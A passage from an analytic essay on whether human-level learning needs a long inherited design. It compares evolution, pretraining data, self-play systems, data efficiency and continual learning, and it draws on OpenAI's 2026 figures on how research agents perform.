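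A training system also does more than speed up arithmetic. Developers remove duplicate and low-quality documents and decide how much of each kind of text to include. For reinforcement learning they need large numbers of tasks with reliable checks, and training signals are part of the learner. If a developer used 100,000 tasks and each check took a kilobyte of code, the checks alone would come to 100 megabytes, several times the most that the genome could hold about the brain. One could reply that the checks belong with the data, because an answer key is more like a schoolbook than an instinct. The line between learner and data isn't sharp, but someone who counts human reward circuits as inherited design should count at least the general methods of scoring as part of the learner.

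Nobody has trained a leading model with a thousand-line program that needs no libraries, and no model matches people at everything, so Nielsen's prediction has not strictly failed. But the principles that produced today's abilities take far fewer than a thousand lines to write down, which is much closer to what he hoped for than to what he predicted. He had advised researchers to act as though a very simple algorithm existed, because the attempt would teach them enough to build a longer one that worked, and that is roughly what happened. Those few lines are another example of a short design that took a long search to find, in this case decades of research.

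### What the models could do by December 2026

AI had reached the level of major research in mathematics. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Models were also writing and testing software with little supervision, on tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days.

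The best figures on everyday research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, adds the figures for technical questions and for building environments:

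| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Success rates varied similarly across broader categories. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but only 43% of work on research infrastructure. Their scores for building environments were among their lowest, and those environments supply the training signals that Marblestone had argued AI research neglected.

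People also still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers also complained that the agents produced careless output that needed close checking, and that they lacked judgment about which experiments were worth running.

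These success rates are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the rates would rise even if the agents had not improved. The rates would understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as they improved. OpenAI itself warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company's data to criticise forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many of these forecasts rely on benchmarks that measure the length of task an AI can complete, and Naam finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, the length of task they could manage grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of human-level ability.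 Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, which favours tidy problems over ordinary ones.

The models' weaknesses also differ from those of people. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best of the previous generation of models read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, although by then AI was earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer models may well read clocks better. Still, a person who can solve Olympiad problems can nearly always tell the time, so models had evidently learned advanced mathematics in a different way from people.

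Large language models have no equivalent of childhood. Developers train them in stages, from ordinary text to conversations to tasks with checked answers, but the network is usually full-sized from the start.

### Evolution's work, inherited through the text

The strongest objection is that the models got their complexity from people. The training text was written by people whose brains were shaped by evolution and education. To predict the next step of a proof or the next line of an argument, a network has to imitate some of the thinking behind it. On this view, the learner can be short only because the data contain the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture.

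In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution." An animal starts life with a brain that evolution has prepared. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a network on a vast number of internet documents. This sets enough of the network's billions of weights that later training doesn't have to start from nothing. In an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that developers are building ghosts, not animals, because the models come from imitating people and their data.

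The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected to the comparison, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He argued that evolution has to compress everything it passes on into 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it is more like a search for a learning algorithm than a way of storing knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the compression was miraculous and that DNA must include learning algorithms, but said that developers want something useful and can only use the methods they have.

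The sizes of the genome and of a large model support Patel. The genome holds 750 megabytes, not 3 gigabytes, and a trillion weights take up over 2,600 times as much. Most of what a network learns in pretraining could not fit in a genome, so pretraining must do what schooling and reading do for a person, as well as any part of what evolution did.

But pretraining may also do some of what evolution did for the brain. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights, and it learns much faster this way than through the gradient descent that produced it. This resembles Zador's two loops, with pretraining as the outer loop and learning from the instructions as the inner one. The model may thus have acquired ways of learning from the text, as well as facts.

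How much this helps the argument from evolution depends on whether the argument is meant to show that the whole system must be complex or that the learner must be. Any system with human abilities may have to contain a great deal of complexity. But if the data supply that complexity, the learner can still be simple, and engineers don't have to design the complexity or even understand it.

Children also learn from data that evolved brains produced. A child who grew up alone would not invent writing, algebra or the scientific method, which took humanity most of its history to invent. If learning from text disqualifies the models as evidence about learners, conversation and schooling should count against the child too. The comparison isn't quite equal, because a child inherits a learning system that human ancestors needed before text existed, while the models did not have to invent language or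 mathematics from direct experience of the world. Nobody has shown that a short learner could invent them that way. The objection does refute the claim that language models have repeated the whole achievement of human evolution.

### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn by playing against themselves avoid the objection within their narrow fields. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, received the rules of Go but no human games. It learned from the results of its own games, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later mastered chess the same way. Without human games in the data, human players' evolved intuitions could not have reached these systems through it.

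Go, however, is an unusually easy environment to learn in, because its rules fit on a page and the final score is unambiguous. The programs also had a built-in method for searching through possible moves. They show that a short learner can outperform people without copying them, but they show this only for an environment with a short description and exact feedback.

Rewards based on checking answers extend this method to mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a simple format. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at problems from a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its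 steps.

R1-Zero is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero about inheritance, because it started from a network that had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human writing. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. If R1-Zero had started with random weights, it would have had almost no correct answers to strengthen. Training on human text provided the cold start that Karpathy describes.

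The research results of 2026 show, though, that models can go beyond the text they learned from. No document contained a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for them to copy. The models may have combined methods that people had invented, as human mathematicians do, but the combination was new. Human text seems to matter most as a starting point, at least in fields where a machine can check its own work.

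### Sutskever on people's reliability

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks people still have a better way of learning. He said in the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice, while a model may fix one error in a program, introduce another, and then bring back the first.

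Evolution is one possible explanation for why people learn from less data than machines. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little data by a machine's standards. But evolution had no chance to prepare people for mathematics or programming. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general learning method, not just better inherited knowledge.

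This is a good argument against explaining every human advantage by priors for particular subjects, but it is weaker against older priors that happen to be useful. Mathematicians use inherited abilities for judging quantities, following paths through space and thinking about cause and effect. Mathematicians are also reliable partly because of paper, colleagues and years of correction. Even if Sutskever is right, a better learning rule could be short, so the argument doesn't support the idea that human learners need a long description.

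He also suggested that emotions help people learn by letting them sense whether they are doing well before the final result is known. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought that emotions might be simple enough for people to map. Marblestone similarly thinks that evolution's main contribution was a set of training signals, but expects the set to be much larger.

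### Learning from less data

Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the 100 million a child hears by age 12. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the model's inefficiency, because the model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. But a model trained on only as many words as a child hears is much less capable than a child.

Until recently, few developers had a strong reason to close this gap, because they could always use more text. But computing power is now growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked how well a network can learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. The usual approach of enlarging the network and repeating the text eventually failed because the network began to memorise it.

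They made two main changes. First, they used much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, like the λ in the formula for the Lion optimiser. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Second, they trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to large numbers of very large networks, they estimated that the combined method could match the standard one with 5.17 times less data. Most of the benefit remained when they trained one smaller network to imitate the group.

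These changes require more computation but add almost nothing to the learner's length. A stronger penalty changes one number, and averaging several networks takes a few lines of code. So at least some of the gap in data efficiency comes from how developers chose to use their resources rather than from a missing set of inherited mechanisms.

Even if a fivefold gain applied at full scale, the model would still need 22,000 times as many words as the child, instead of 110,000 times. Methods that give a network a better start, such as training it first on piano music, have also had moderate effects so far. Nobody knows whether closing the rest of the gap requires a richer prior, better training signals, more use of sight and sound, or an undiscovered learning rule. This gap is the best remaining evidence that the human learner has something important that the models lack.

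### Learning on the job and learning to move

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it. Marblestone wrote in an Asterisk essay that no AI of the time was capable of fully continuous learning. A model can adapt to a new job to some extent by keeping notes, searching old records and using examples in its instructions, but it doesn't turn months of experience into skill as a new employee would.

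Sutskever thinks the ability to learn on the job will matter more than knowing everything at the start. He pictures an advanced AI as a very able and eager 15-year-old who knows little about any particular job and learns each one by doing it. That would restore one part of childhood, a period of learning in the world under other people's guidance, without requiring the rest. Different copies could learn different jobs at the same time, and developers might be able to combine what they learned, which no one can do with human brains.

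It isn't clear that continuous learning needs a complex design. The simplest method would be to keep applying gradient descent after a model is released. But new training can damage old skills, and the model can learn bad lessons from mistakes or malicious users. Brains must have some way of protecting what they know while they learn more, and nobody knows how long a description of it would be.

Physical skill is a harder case for defenders of short learners, because robots still move much less easily than animals. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that a person can get much better at controlling an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within a few hours, with no new research and no change in the brain's design. By his standard, a truly general AI would not need engineers to invent a robotics algorithm, because its own learning algorithm would already serve that purpose.

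The person in this example brings two or more decades of experience with a body, and circuits for movement that evolved long before humans. A fair comparison would give a machine as much practice before introducing the new robot. Because robots have so little recorded movement to learn from, we can't tell whether the present gap comes from missing data or missing design. Still, Sutskever's argument suggests that inherited priors matter more for movement than for mathematics. If so, a machine with human physical skill may need a longer learner, or much more practice in simulation, than a machine that only reasons.

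### Byrnes's doubts since June 2025

Byrnes goes further than Sutskever. He wrote in June 2025 that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, because they lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he believes the human cortex has. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this without outside guidance. The AI systems of 2025 could do parts of it, but people repeatedly had to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

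He expects a different kind of learner to do such things after training from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. That year's largest models used more than 10²⁴ operations, so his figure is roughly 10²¹ or 10²². Cotra's estimate for a human brain up to the age of 32 is much higher, at 10²⁴. His forecast therefore depends on a low estimate of the brain's computation as well as on an algorithm nobody has discovered.

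To explain how a simple core of intelligence could exist and still be undiscovered, Byrnes compared it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might turn out to be elegant even though nobody had found one. Seventeen months later, a proof was found with the help of AI. The comparison still illustrates how long a search can take, since the problem had resisted experts for over a century. But AI's role in the proof makes it harder to maintain, as he did, that existing AI lacks whatever it takes to make deep discoveries.

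Byrnes also predicted that language models would only be helpful tools in the search for a new kind of AI, like the software library PyTorch. OpenAI's researchers were already treating them as more than that. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They might be too enthusiastic about their own product, but they were considering it as a replacement for a colleague, which nobody would do with a software library.

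Other evidence still fits Byrnes's view. No AI is known to have built a billion-dollar company unaided. OpenAI's agents failed to complete 65% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and people still chose the direction of the research. Discoveries in mathematics are also an imperfect test, because every step of a proof can be checked, unlike a business plan. A shortfall in 2026 can't confirm his claim about what language models will never do, but one clear success would refute it. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which makes such a success look more likely than it did when he wrote.

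Whichever way that turns out, Byrnes is no ally of the argument from evolution, since he expects the missing algorithm to be simple.
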